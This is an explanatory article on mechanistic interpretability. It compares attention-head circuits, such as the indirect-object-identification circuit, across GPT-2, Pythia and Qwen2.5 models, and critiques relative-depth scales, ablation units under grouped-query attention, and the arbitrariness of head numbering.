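# Comparing attention-head circuits across language models of different sizes

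## Attention-head circuits and the problem of comparing them across model sizes

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by breaking it into components. For language models, researchers often describe the result as a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. Many of these components are attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. A head's address gives its layer number and its number within that layer, both counted from 0, so head (9, 9) is the tenth head of the tenth layer. An address identifies exactly one head within a model. But models of different sizes have different numbers of layers and heads, so an address from a small model may refer to an unrelated head in a larger one.

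### What one attention head computes

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately.

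*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as keeping a running sum, called the residual stream, at each token position. The stream is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output back, so a head in layer 2 can influence a head in layer 9 directly, without going through the layers in between. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

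An attention head has four matrices. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, the query matrix gives $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and the key matrix gives $k_j = W_K x_j$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$ measures how well the two match, and a softmax turns these products into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to 1. The value matrix gives $v_j = W_V x_j$. The head takes the weighted sum of the values, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, multiplies it by the output matrix, and adds the result, $W_O r_i$, to the residual stream. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies and in what form.

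The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together, so their order doesn't affect the result. A head's position within its layer is therefore arbitrary in the standard architecture, as Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. But the layer a head is in determines which components' outputs it can read and which components can read its output.

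### From head scores to a circuit

Much of the work on circuits uses one small grammatical task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model receives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's four GPT-2 models, averages 3.56. At that difference, the correct name is about 35 times as probable as the repeated one.

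Researchers test whether a head contributes by intervening on it and measuring the change in the logit difference. Ablation replaces the head's output with either zeros or its average output over a reference set of prompts. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a head's usual level of output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation, so they used averages. Their reference sentences kept the grammar of the originals but contained three unrelated names, so the average preserves the information that a name belongs in that position but not which name it is.

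Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. Researchers run the model on one prompt and save its activations. They then run it on a second prompt while replacing one activation with the saved version, and record the change in the logits. They repeat this for every component of interest. The two prompts might differ only in which of the two people is the giver.

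The direction of the patch can change which heads are identified in the same network. Patching from the altered prompt into the normal run shows which heads the behaviour needs, while patching from the normal prompt into the altered run shows which heads are enough to restore it. If a later head needs input from two earlier heads, breaking either one damages the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If the later head needs input from only one of the two, breaking one does no damage and restoring one is enough. Zhang and Nanda (2023) likewise found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the choice of metric and of altered prompt could lead to different results.

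These methods give each head a score, so deciding which heads belong to a circuit requires a cutoff. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) keep the top K% of components for each example, trying values of K from 1 to 30, and then keep the components that recur in a given share of the examples. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) score the connections between components and search for the smallest set that retains at least 80% of the model's performance. The choice of cutoff affects comparisons between model sizes because a percentage rule fixes the circuit's size in advance as a share of the model, while a performance rule lets it vary. Using their performance rule, Tigges and colleagues found that larger models tend to have larger circuits.

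The usual check on the finished list is faithfulness. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, runs the task again, and computes

$$\text{faithfulness} = 100 \times \frac{\text{logit difference with only the circuit intact}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}}.$$

A value near 100% means that the circuit alone roughly reproduces the model's performance on the task, though other circuits might do so too.

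### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues built their circuit backwards from the output, using a narrower technique they named path patching. It changes what one head sends to one chosen destination and leaves the head's other routes unchanged, which reveals which heads feed into which others. They first patched the route from each head to the logits and found three heads with a large positive effect. They then looked for the heads that shape those three heads' queries, and continued back through earlier heads in the same way. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, grouped into seven classes.

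| Head role | Addresses in GPT-2 small | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | (2, 2), (4, 11) | Attend to the token just before and copy information about it one position forward |
| Duplicate-token | (0, 1), (0, 10), (3, 0) | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal where the first one stood |
| Induction | (5, 5), (5, 8), (5, 9), (6, 9) | Attend from the second "John" to the token that followed the first |
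| S-inhibition | (7, 3), (7, 9), (8, 6), (8, 10) | Carry the signal about the repeated subject to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from it |
| Name mover | (9, 6), (9, 9), (10, 0) | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | (10, 7), (11, 10) | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | (9, 0), (9, 7), (10, 1), (10, 2), (10, 6), (10, 10), (11, 2), (11, 9) | Contribute little normally and compensate when the name movers are missing |

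The induction heads depend on the previous-token heads, which write information about "John" to the following token's position, where the induction heads use it. The evidence is also stronger for some roles than for others. Heads (0, 10), (5, 8) and (5, 9) have blurred attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues label them "fuzzy" members of their classes.

The researchers found the backup heads when they checked whether they had missed any name movers. Knocking out all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads made up the loss. Wang and colleagues included eight of these other heads in the circuit, using a 2% cut-off that they call arbitrary. Nearly a third of the heads in the field's most studied circuit are therefore there because of that cut-off.

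With everything else ablated, the 26 heads keep 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, a shortfall of 0.46. A 13-head version without the backup heads, negative name movers and fuzzy heads comes within 0.1 of the full model. Faithfulness therefore doesn't show which circuit is more complete, so Wang and colleagues added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still perform alike. The smaller circuit fails this test more easily because the full model still has its backup heads. But a deliberate search for damaging removals found a gap of up to 3.09 between the 26-head circuit and the full model, so the larger circuit is incomplete too.

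The 87% also depends on how it was measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-tested the same circuit using other reasonable procedures. Ablating the connections outside the circuit, rather than whole heads as in the original test, raised the median score well above 100%. Ablating at every token position, including those where a circuit head has no specified role, consistently lowered it.

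### Why addresses do not carry over

GPT-2 comes in four sizes. Two papers on other subjects, *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) and *MARS-M* (2025), list the dimensions and give the same layer and head counts.

| Model | Parameters (approx.) | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Layers after layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | 12 | 144 | 2 |
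| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 24 | 16 | 384 | 14 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 36 | 20 | 720 | 26 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 48 | 25 | 1,200 | 38 |

In GPT-2 small, head (9, 9) is a name mover that writes almost directly to the output. In GPT-2 XL, the head at the same address is in the first quarter of the network, with 38 layers after it. Only 144 of XL's 1,200 head addresses also exist in GPT-2 small, all in that first quarter. If XL's name movers are also late in the network, none of them can share an address with a head in GPT-2 small.

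The standard way to put a number on the agreement between two circuits is Jaccard overlap, the number of heads they share divided by the number of heads in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The overlap score runs from 0 for circuits with no heads in common to 1 for identical circuits. Suppose a circuit in GPT-2 small consists of the heads (2, 2), (5, 5), (8, 6), (9, 9) and (10, 0), written as (layer, head), and the circuit in a second model of the same shape consists of (2, 2), (5, 5), (8, 6), (7, 1) and (11, 4). The circuits share three of seven distinct heads, so their overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43. Now suppose that GPT-2 medium, which is twice as deep, does the same work at the same relative depths, with heads (4, 2), (10, 5), (16, 6), (18, 9) and (20, 0). Its overlap with the first circuit is 0, even though the two are alike by construction, because doubling the depth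 changes every layer number.

Researchers therefore commonly convert layer numbers, and sometimes head numbers too, into relative positions before comparing circuits. The resulting overlap score still needs a baseline, because overlap can be low even within a single model. The 13-head and 26-head versions of the IOI circuit, which describe the same model on the same task, overlap by exactly 0.5. Li and Subramani ran two automated scoring methods, both fast approximations to patching, on five models and six tasks. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task in the same model overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so the method mattered more than the task. Their circuits include MLP blocks as well as heads, so the figures do not transfer directly to lists of heads, but a score of 0.23 between two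 models would be weak evidence that the models differ unless the same method produced both circuits.

### Roles, places and connections

Two models can have "the same circuit" in at least three senses. Trott distinguishes several ways in which a finding about one model might hold in another, including function (whether both models have heads that do the same job), position (whether those heads sit in similar places) and relation (whether they interact with other components in the same way). An overlap score on rescaled addresses measures only position. It can be low when both models have the same roles at different relative depths, and it can be high when heads in matching places do different jobs.

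The evidence on roles is encouraging within one family of models. Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia, a suite of open models released with checkpoints from throughout training, at sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The types of head involved in IOI, and the overall algorithm, tended to recur across sizes. However, copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a word the model already predicts strongly, work against the right answer in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia by suppressing the wrong name.

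In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a sparse set of heads acting directly on the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that IOI depends on different heads and different types of attention pattern across models of around a billion parameters with different architectures. Because the heads in these models differ in their roles, rescaling layer and head numbers could not make the circuits match.

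An attention head's position can be related to its function. Trott gives the example of induction heads, which appear in models of many sizes and tend to occupy similar relative positions. But this relationship needs to be established separately for each role.

Connections between heads need their own evidence, because two models might each contain a previous-token head and an induction head without the first feeding the second. Comparisons of heads and of connections can give very different results even when the models are the same size. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared a dense and a sparse version of the same eight-layer transformer, trained to predict steps in logical proofs, so head addresses matched without any conversion. The two sets of top-ten heads overlapped strongly, but groups of connections overlapped little,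 in some cases close to a random baseline. Much of the agreement between the head sets depended on how ties were broken. When Sheng and Fu chose at random among heads with equal scores, instead of using a fixed rule, the overlap fell sharply. A fixed rule can select the same addresses in both models regardless of what the heads at those addresses do.

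## The strongest head in six Pythia and Qwen2.5 models: placing layers on a common scale

Layers run one after another, so dividing a layer's number by the model's total number of layers gives a position that researchers can compare across models. Heads within a layer have no such order, so the simplest comparisons use only layers. This rescaling can reverse a conclusion. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports that the most important IOI head sits deeper in larger Pythia models. The head's layer number does rise with model size, but its position relative to the total number of layers moves earlier and then stays the same.

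### Three formulas for relative depth

Let $\ell$ be a layer's number, counted from 0, and $L$ the number of layers. Three formulas are commonly used, and they differ mainly in the values they assign to the first and last layers.

| Formula | First layer | Last layer | Last layer of 12 | Last layer of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell/L$ | 0 | $1 - 1/L$ | 0.917 | 0.979 |
| $\ell/(L-1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
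| $(\ell+0.5)/L$ | $1/(2L)$ | $1 - 1/(2L)$ | 0.958 | 0.990 |

The ratio $\ell/L$ is the share of layers that have already run when layer $\ell$ begins. The first layer has the same value in every model, but the last layer's value rises with the number of layers, so a head in the final layer of GPT-2 small gets a lower value than one in the final layer of GPT-2 XL.

Dividing the layer index by $L-1$ aligns models at both ends, with the first layer at 0 and the last at 1. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how vision-language models read bar charts, defines depth this way and warns that two layers at the same value need not perform the same computation. The formula is awkward for very shallow models because it gives a two-layer model only the values 0 and 1 and is undefined for a one-layer model.

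The half-step version, $(\ell+0.5)/L$, treats each layer as a slice of the network and measures depth at the middle of the slice. Suppose each layer of a 12-layer model does the work of two consecutive layers in a 24-layer model. Layer 8 of 12 then corresponds to layers 16 and 17 of 24, and its half-step depth of 0.708 is exactly midway between theirs, 0.688 and 0.729. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) uses the same half-step to convert the ranks of layers' scores into numbers between 0 and 1.

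The half-step value and $\ell/(L-1)$ are equal in the middle of the network and differ most at the ends, by $1/(2L)$, which is 0.042 for 12 layers. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) counts layers from 1 and divides by $L$, so the first layer of an eight-layer model is at 0.125 and the last is at 1. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses $(\ell+1)/(L+1)$, so no layer is at 0 or 1.

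These differences are small, but so are some of the trends that readers might see in published figures. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) examines heads that help predict whether a model's answer is right. On one question set, the layers with the most predictive heads have an average relative depth (layer number divided by number of layers) of 0.532 in Qwen3-1.7B, 0.519 in Qwen3-8B and 0.513 in Qwen3-32B. The smallest of these models has 28 layers and the largest has 64. If $\ell/L$ were the same in all three models with layers counted from 0, counting from 1 instead would make it fall by $1/28 - 1/64$, or 0.020, from the smallest model to the largest, which is as large as the whole reported decline.

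### The experiment

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models. Pythia uses standard attention, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. Venkatesh argues that this difference predicts a circuit's concentration better than model size does.

For the IOI task, Venkatesh sampled 500 sentences per model and kept those in which both names were single tokens. A head's score is the drop in logit difference when that head alone is ablated, measured on only 20 sentences. Venkatesh then ablated heads one by one in greedy order over the full set and counted how many it took to remove 80% of the model's performance. A low count means the behaviour depends on few heads.

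Two more tasks serve as checks. The induction task uses 200 random sequences. In each one, a pair of tokens appears, the first token of the pair appears again later, and the model has to predict the second. The factual-recall task uses 493 facts with one-token answers, such as the capital of France. Venkatesh ran it once with the facts each model knew and once with only the facts every model in the family knew.

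| Model | IOI logit difference | IOI top head score | IOI: heads to 80% damage | Induction: heads to 80% | Factual recall: heads to 80% (own facts / shared facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.290 | 0.108 | 5 | over 20 | 135 / 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.408 | 0.231 | 2 | 22 | 36 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.546 | 0.250 | 3 | 28 | 4 / 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.389 | 0.772 | 1 | 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.368 | 1.860 | 1 | 6 | 1 / 1 |
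| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.791 | 0.948 | 1 | 6 | 1 / 1 |

Pythia-160M does worse than chance on the induction task, so it has no working circuit to break and its count means little. The finding that the circuit is spread out in the larger Pythia models fits other evidence. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that mean-ablating the five heads with the clearest induction pattern removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit that models get from repeated text.

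Tigges and colleagues found that circuits grow with model size in the same family, but the IOI column doesn't show this. Both results can be right, because Tigges and colleagues counted what a model needs to do the task, whereas Venkatesh counted what has to be removed before the model fails.

Venkatesh notes that the top head scores in Qwen2.5 are four to eight times those in Pythia. Part of that gap comes from two of the Qwen2.5 models having larger baseline logit differences. As a share of each model's baseline, the Qwen2.5 scores are 2.4 to 5.3 times as large as Pythia's.

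The baseline logit differences are all low. At 0.290, the correct name is about 1.3 times as probable as the wrong one, and at 0.546, about 1.7 times. GPT-2 small reached 3.56 on the sentences that Wang and colleagues wrote. A head's contribution is harder to measure when the model gives the correct name only a small advantage, as the Pythia models do here.

### The top head's position in Pythia

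The layers of the top IOI heads, on each scale, are as follows.

| Model | Layers | Top head's layer | $\ell/L$ | $\ell/(L-1)$ | $(\ell+0.5)/L$ | Layers after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 11 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 23 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0 |
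| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 27 |

Pythia suits this kind of comparison because, as *Pythia* (2023) explains, its models have the same architecture and order of training data at every size. Venkatesh writes that the top head's layer shifts "progressively deeper with scale", from 8 to 12 to 16. As relative depths, $\ell/(L-1)$, these layers are 0.73, 0.52, and 0.52. The top head is therefore relatively earlier in the middle model than in the smallest, and at almost the same point, just past halfway, in the two larger models. The other two formulas show the same pattern.

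The shift is also only about two layers. The head in Pythia-160M would have to be in layer 5.7 to have a relative depth of 0.52. One layer is 9% of the scale in a 12-layer model and 3% in a 32-layer model, so relative depths from small models are coarse. There may still be a real effect, because a computation that needs several steps in sequence takes up a larger fraction of a shallow network. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports induction heads in the last layer of small attention-only models but mostly before the midpoint in models with 24 and 40 layers.

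Another way to place the top head is to count the layers after it. There are three in Pythia-160M, 11 in Pythia-1.4B and 15 in Pythia-6.9B. This count bears on what the head might be doing. The name movers of GPT-2 small have one or two layers after them and write almost directly to the output. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) patched the heads of that model again and found that the same ones, in layers 9 and 10, account for most of the effect. Pythia-160M also has 12 layers, so the two models can be compared without rescaling, and its top head, in layer 8, is one or two layers earlier than the name movers. A head with 15 layers after it could be a name mover too, but it could just as well be passing information to later heads. Venkatesh ranks the heads by their effect on the task and does not establish their roles, so the three top heads may not be counterparts.

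### How much one head can show

The top head is the one with the highest of many noisy scores. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads, each scored on 20 sentences, and a close runner-up in a different layer could easily rank first on another sample. Venkatesh also lists the five highest-scoring heads for each model, which allows a rough check.

| Model | Layers of the five top IOI heads, in rank order | Mean relative depth, $\ell/(L-1)$ |
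|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 8, 7, 3, 1, 11 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 12, 10, 0, 23, 15 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16, 24, 27, 25, 23 | 0.74 |

Averaging five heads instead of using only the top one changes the trend again. The two smaller models have similar mean depths and the largest has a later one, which fits neither "deeper with scale" nor "earlier, then constant". In Pythia-6.9B, the top head is the earliest of the five, and the other four are all in layers 23 to 27. In Pythia-1.4B, the five heads range from the first layer to the last, and only the top head is close to their mean.

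The Qwen2.5 results give some idea of how uncertain the scores are. Venkatesh ablated the top head of each Qwen2.5 model a second time to check that it was necessary. The logit difference fell by 0.535, 2.398 and 0.709 in order of model size, compared with original scores of 0.772, 1.860 and 0.948. The most likely explanation is that the scores come from the 20-sentence sample and the check from the full set, though the paper does not say so. If that is right, scores from 20 sentences can be off by 22% to 44%. An error of that size would not change the top rank of a head whose ablation eliminates the behaviour, but it could easily reorder Pythia's heads.

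The choice of test items also affects which layer the top head is in. On factual recall, the top head of Pythia-1.4B is in layer 12 for the facts that model knows and in layer 23 for the facts all the Pythia models know. In Pythia-6.9B it moves from layer 4 to layer 16. These shifts within a single model are 0.48 and 0.39 in relative depth, about twice the 0.21 that separates Pythia-160M from the larger Pythia models on IOI. Venkatesh takes this as evidence that Pythia's circuits depend on how hard the facts are, which may be true, but shifts this large also make one head's layer a poor basis for a claim about scale.

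### From the last layer to the first in Qwen2.5

In Qwen2.5, the top IOI head is at relative depth 1 in the 0.5B model and at relative depth 0 in the 1.5B and 7B models. This is the largest change possible on this scale. Venkatesh interprets it as a threshold above which circuits in models with grouped-query attention reorganise into the earliest layer.

The three Qwen2.5 models don't isolate the effect of scale very well, because the two that agree with each other both have 28 layers, while Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24. But a difference of four layers could hardly explain why the top head's position moves across the whole network. A more basic question is whether "the top head" refers to the same kind of object in Qwen2.5 as in Pythia, and whether ablating it tests the same kind of thing.

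### Grouped-query attention and the choice of counting unit

In standard multi-head attention, a layer with 12 heads has 12 sets of queries, 12 of keys and 12 of values. A model generating a long text needs a lot of memory to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Grouped-query attention needs less because several query heads share one set of keys and values. *GQA* (2023), which introduced it, presents the design as a compromise between standard attention and an older scheme in which all the query heads in a layer share a single set.

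If a layer has $n_q$ query heads and $n_{kv}$ key-value heads, each key-value head serves $r = n_q/n_{kv}$ query heads. Query head $h$ uses key-value head $g = \lfloor h/r \rfloor$, and at position $i$ it computes

$$r_i^{(h)} = \sum_j A_{ij}^{(h)}\, v_j^{(g)}.$$

Each query head still has its own queries, attention weights $A^{(h)}$ and part of the output matrix, so two query heads in one group can attend to different tokens and perform different functions. But they share the values $v^{(g)}$, so setting those values to zero also sets the output of every query head in the group to zero.

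So "one head" can mean one query head or one key-value head, and the number of query heads per key-value head depends on the model. *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026) counts query heads, and lists four per key-value head in Llama-3.2-1B, six in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Qwen2.5-7B also has seven, and Pythia always has one.

Venkatesh describes the method only as ablating each (layer, head) pair, without specifying whether a "head" is a query head or a key-value (KV) head. But he writes in an appendix that "ablating one KV head ablates an entire row of query heads simultaneously", and elsewhere calls the intervention value zeroing. The published head lists fit this. The top five IOI heads, in ranked order, are heads 0 to 4 of layer 23 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where heads 0 to 6 share one KV head, and heads 6 to 10 of layer 0 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where heads 6 to 11 share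 one. Heads with separate effects would almost never rank in numerical order, but heads with identical scores would if the program listed ties by number.

The top heads for factual recall follow the same pattern. Head 7 in the 0.5B model, head 6 in the 1.5B model and head 0 in the 7B model are each the lowest-numbered head in their group. The top five IOI heads in Qwen2.5-7B are a partial exception. They are heads 1 to 5 of layer 0, which all belong to one group, but if the heads in that group had tied exactly, head 0 should have ranked first. The evidence strongly suggests that a single ablation in Qwen2.5 removed a key-value head and the six or seven query heads that share it.

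Recounting the IOI results in query heads changes the comparison.

| Model | Ablations to 80% damage | Query heads silenced | Share of the model's query heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | 5 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 7 | 2.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7 | 0.9% |

By this count, every Qwen2.5 model lost more query heads than its Pythia counterpart, and in the two larger pairs it also lost a greater share of its heads. Only one of the six or seven may have mattered, in which case Qwen2.5's circuit is as concentrated as Venkatesh claims. Zeroing the shared values can't settle this, but zeroing the output of one query head at a time could, since each head has its own output. Another fair test would be to remove Pythia's heads in blocks of six or seven.

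The induction results are ambiguous for the same reason. Six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B might cover as many as 36 query heads, and Pythia-1.4B needed 22. On factual recall most of the gap remains, because six or seven query heads are far fewer than the 36 to 135 that most of the Pythia runs needed. The exception is Pythia-6.9B, which failed after four on its own facts. The unit is uncertain here too, because the text attributes a 97.2% loss of accuracy in Qwen2.5-1.5B to one key-value head in layer 0, while the table caption attributes it to all the heads in that layer.

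### General damage from ablating layer 0

A large drop in performance doesn't prove that the ablated heads belong to a circuit for the task. The model could need them for any text. This is most likely in layer 0, because all later layers build on its output.

The Qwen2.5 results look a lot like such general damage. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top head for both IOI and factual recall is head 6 of layer 0. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top heads for the two tasks are heads 1 and 0 of layer 0, respectively, which share a key-value head. Tracking which of two people gave something away has little in common with recalling the capital of France, so if damaging one component destroys both abilities, that component more plausibly supports the model's processing in general than belongs to two separate circuits.

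Some other models have similarly fragile first layers. *Stochastic Sparse Attention for Memory-Bound Inference* (2026) describes an experiment that forced every token in one layer to attend to a single, randomly sampled token. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this badly damaged results on general benchmarks when applied to the first layer, and no other layer was nearly so sensitive. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, however, the fragile layers were in the middle. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) reports that access to earlier tokens matters much more in the bottom layers than in the top ones.

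Setting values to zero makes the problem worse, because it also removes any constant output that later layers depend on. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives this reason for preferring mean ablation when judging first-layer heads. In the paper's small model, mean-ablating those heads raised the squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which suggests that their output hardly depended on the input.

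Venkatesh ran a control, ablating a randomly chosen head from a middle layer, and it caused no damage, so removing a head does not always break the model. The control doesn't test whether layer 0 is special, because the ablated head was not in layer 0. Measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text after the same ablation would be more informative.

The strongest evidence for a task-specific effect is that the two smaller Qwen2.5 models came to prefer the wrong name, whereas a generally broken model might be indifferent between the two. This evidence is inconclusive because the wrong name appears twice in an IOI sentence and the right name only once, so a damaged model that merely repeats frequent words would also choose wrongly. In Qwen2.5-7B, the logit difference fell to 0.082, which is close to indifference.

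Activation patching avoids the problem because it leaves in place whatever a head contributes to both of the paired sentences. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, used it to search for IOI circuits in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Head (25, 9), at a relative depth of 0.93, was in all five circuits found, and head (19, 6), at 0.70, was in four. The task is the same and the model is nearly the same, but the important heads are in late layers rather than layer 0. Five instances are a small sample, and instruction tuning might have shifted the circuit somewhat, but it is unlikely to have moved it from the first layer to the 26th.

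Studies of other tasks also found the strongest heads in the middle and later layers. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, patched models that were answering questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". The head with the largest effect was in layer 24 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, at relative depths of 0.69 and 0.67. In two Qwen3 models it was at 0.63. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) looked for heads that select and copy the right option in multiple-choice questions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best ones were in layers 16 to 22, at relative depths of 0.59 to 0.81.

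Venkatesh's own induction results agree with these. For induction, the paper scores heads by how strongly they attend to the right token, not by ablation, and the high-scoring heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B cluster around layers 14 to 20. The jump to layer 0 appears only in the ablation scores, so it is weak evidence that the IOI circuit moved.

### Architecture, training and the reported threshold

Venkatesh acknowledges that the study cannot fully separate attention design from training, since the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum* (2026) points out that they also differ in other parts of the architecture. Pythia runs the attention and the MLP of each layer in parallel, while Qwen2.5 runs them in sequence and uses a different kind of MLP and a different normalisation. The parallel design affects comparisons of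 depth because an MLP in Pythia does not receive the output of the attention heads in its own layer, so a layer is not quite the same unit of sequential computation in the two families. The factual recall prompts also differed, with plain sentences to complete for Pythia and a question-and-answer format for Qwen2.5.

As Venkatesh says, a proper test would train matched models with and without grouped-query attention. Until someone does, other models with the design offer a partial check. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B both use it, and Bhardia and colleagues concluded that number comparison in those two is spread over many heads, unlike in the Qwen models. The head scores alone don't show this, since the gap between the top two heads is wider in Llama (0.23 and 0.09) than in Qwen2.5-7B (0.22 and 0.13). Their better evidence is that in Llama and Gemma the answer was already readable from the residual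 stream before the top head's layer, so that head was passing on or strengthening a signal that other components had produced. If number comparison is spread out in these two models, grouped-query attention alone does not cause concentration.

The claim of a sudden change between 0.5B and 1.5B is also uncertain because the paper gives two different counts for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The text states in one place that all three Qwen2.5 models break after exactly one ablation, and in another that this model needs eight. The results table gives one. If eight is correct, factual recall does depend on fewer heads in the larger models, and that change needs explaining. If one is correct, the count is the same at every size and only the location changes, from layer 4 to layer 0. Separate layer-0 measurements show a 36.4% loss of accuracy in the smallest model and more than 90% in the other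 two. This supports a growing dependence on layer 0 whichever count is correct, but it doesn't show that the heads for recalling facts moved there.

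## Previous-token heads in models trained from different seeds: what a head's number means

Some comparisons rescale both a head's layer number and its number within the layer. Head 9 in a 12-head layer, for example, gets a relative head position of 9/11, or 0.82, and the nearest head in a 16-head layer is head 12, at 0.80. Unless one model descends from the other, two heads with the same relative head position are no more likely to do the same job than two heads picked at random from the same layers, because the architecture makes the heads within a layer interchangeable.

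### Reordering the heads of a layer

Software stores each of a layer's four attention matrices as a stack of slices, one per head. A head's number is the place of its slices in the stack. In a layer with $H$ heads, the attention heads together add this vector to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$o_i = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} W_O^{(h)} \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{(h)}\, W_V^{(h)} x_j.$$

The attention weights $A^{(h)}$ depend only on the input and on head $h$'s own query and key slices. Let $\pi$ be any reordering of the numbers 0 to $H-1$, and move into slot $h$ all four slices that used to be in slot $\pi(h)$. The layer now computes

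$$o'_i = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} W_O^{(\pi(h))} \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{(\pi(h))}\, W_V^{(\pi(h))} x_j = o_i,$$

because the sum contains the same terms in a different order. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, give the same derivation. Every later layer receives the same input as before, so the model's predictions don't change.

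A 12-head layer has 12!, or 479,001,600, equivalent orderings. GPT-2 small's name movers (9, 6) and (9, 9) could be renumbered (9, 0) and (9, 1) without changing the model's behaviour. Layers can't be reordered like this, because the input to a head in layer 9 includes the outputs of the heads in layers 0 to 8.

The symmetry applies only to whole heads. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) reports a small numerical check in which exchanging two complete heads preserved a summary of the layer to within $10^{-16}$, while exchanging a single coordinate between two heads changed the attention output. So the head is a real unit of the computation, even though its number is arbitrary.

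### Why training favours no number

The symmetry shows that any numbering would work equally well, but not that training uses all numberings equally often. A training procedure could in principle tend to put previous-token heads in slot 0. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions that rule this out. The conditions involve the random starting weights, $\theta_0$, and the whole training procedure, $T$.

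1. The reordered starting weights $\pi(\theta_0)$ are exactly as probable as $\theta_0$.
2. Training a reordered model gives the reordered version of the same trained model: $T(\pi(\theta_0)) = \pi(T(\theta_0))$.

If both hold, a trained model and every reordered copy of it are equally probable. If a layer ends up with exactly one previous-token head, that head has probability $1/H$ of having any given number.

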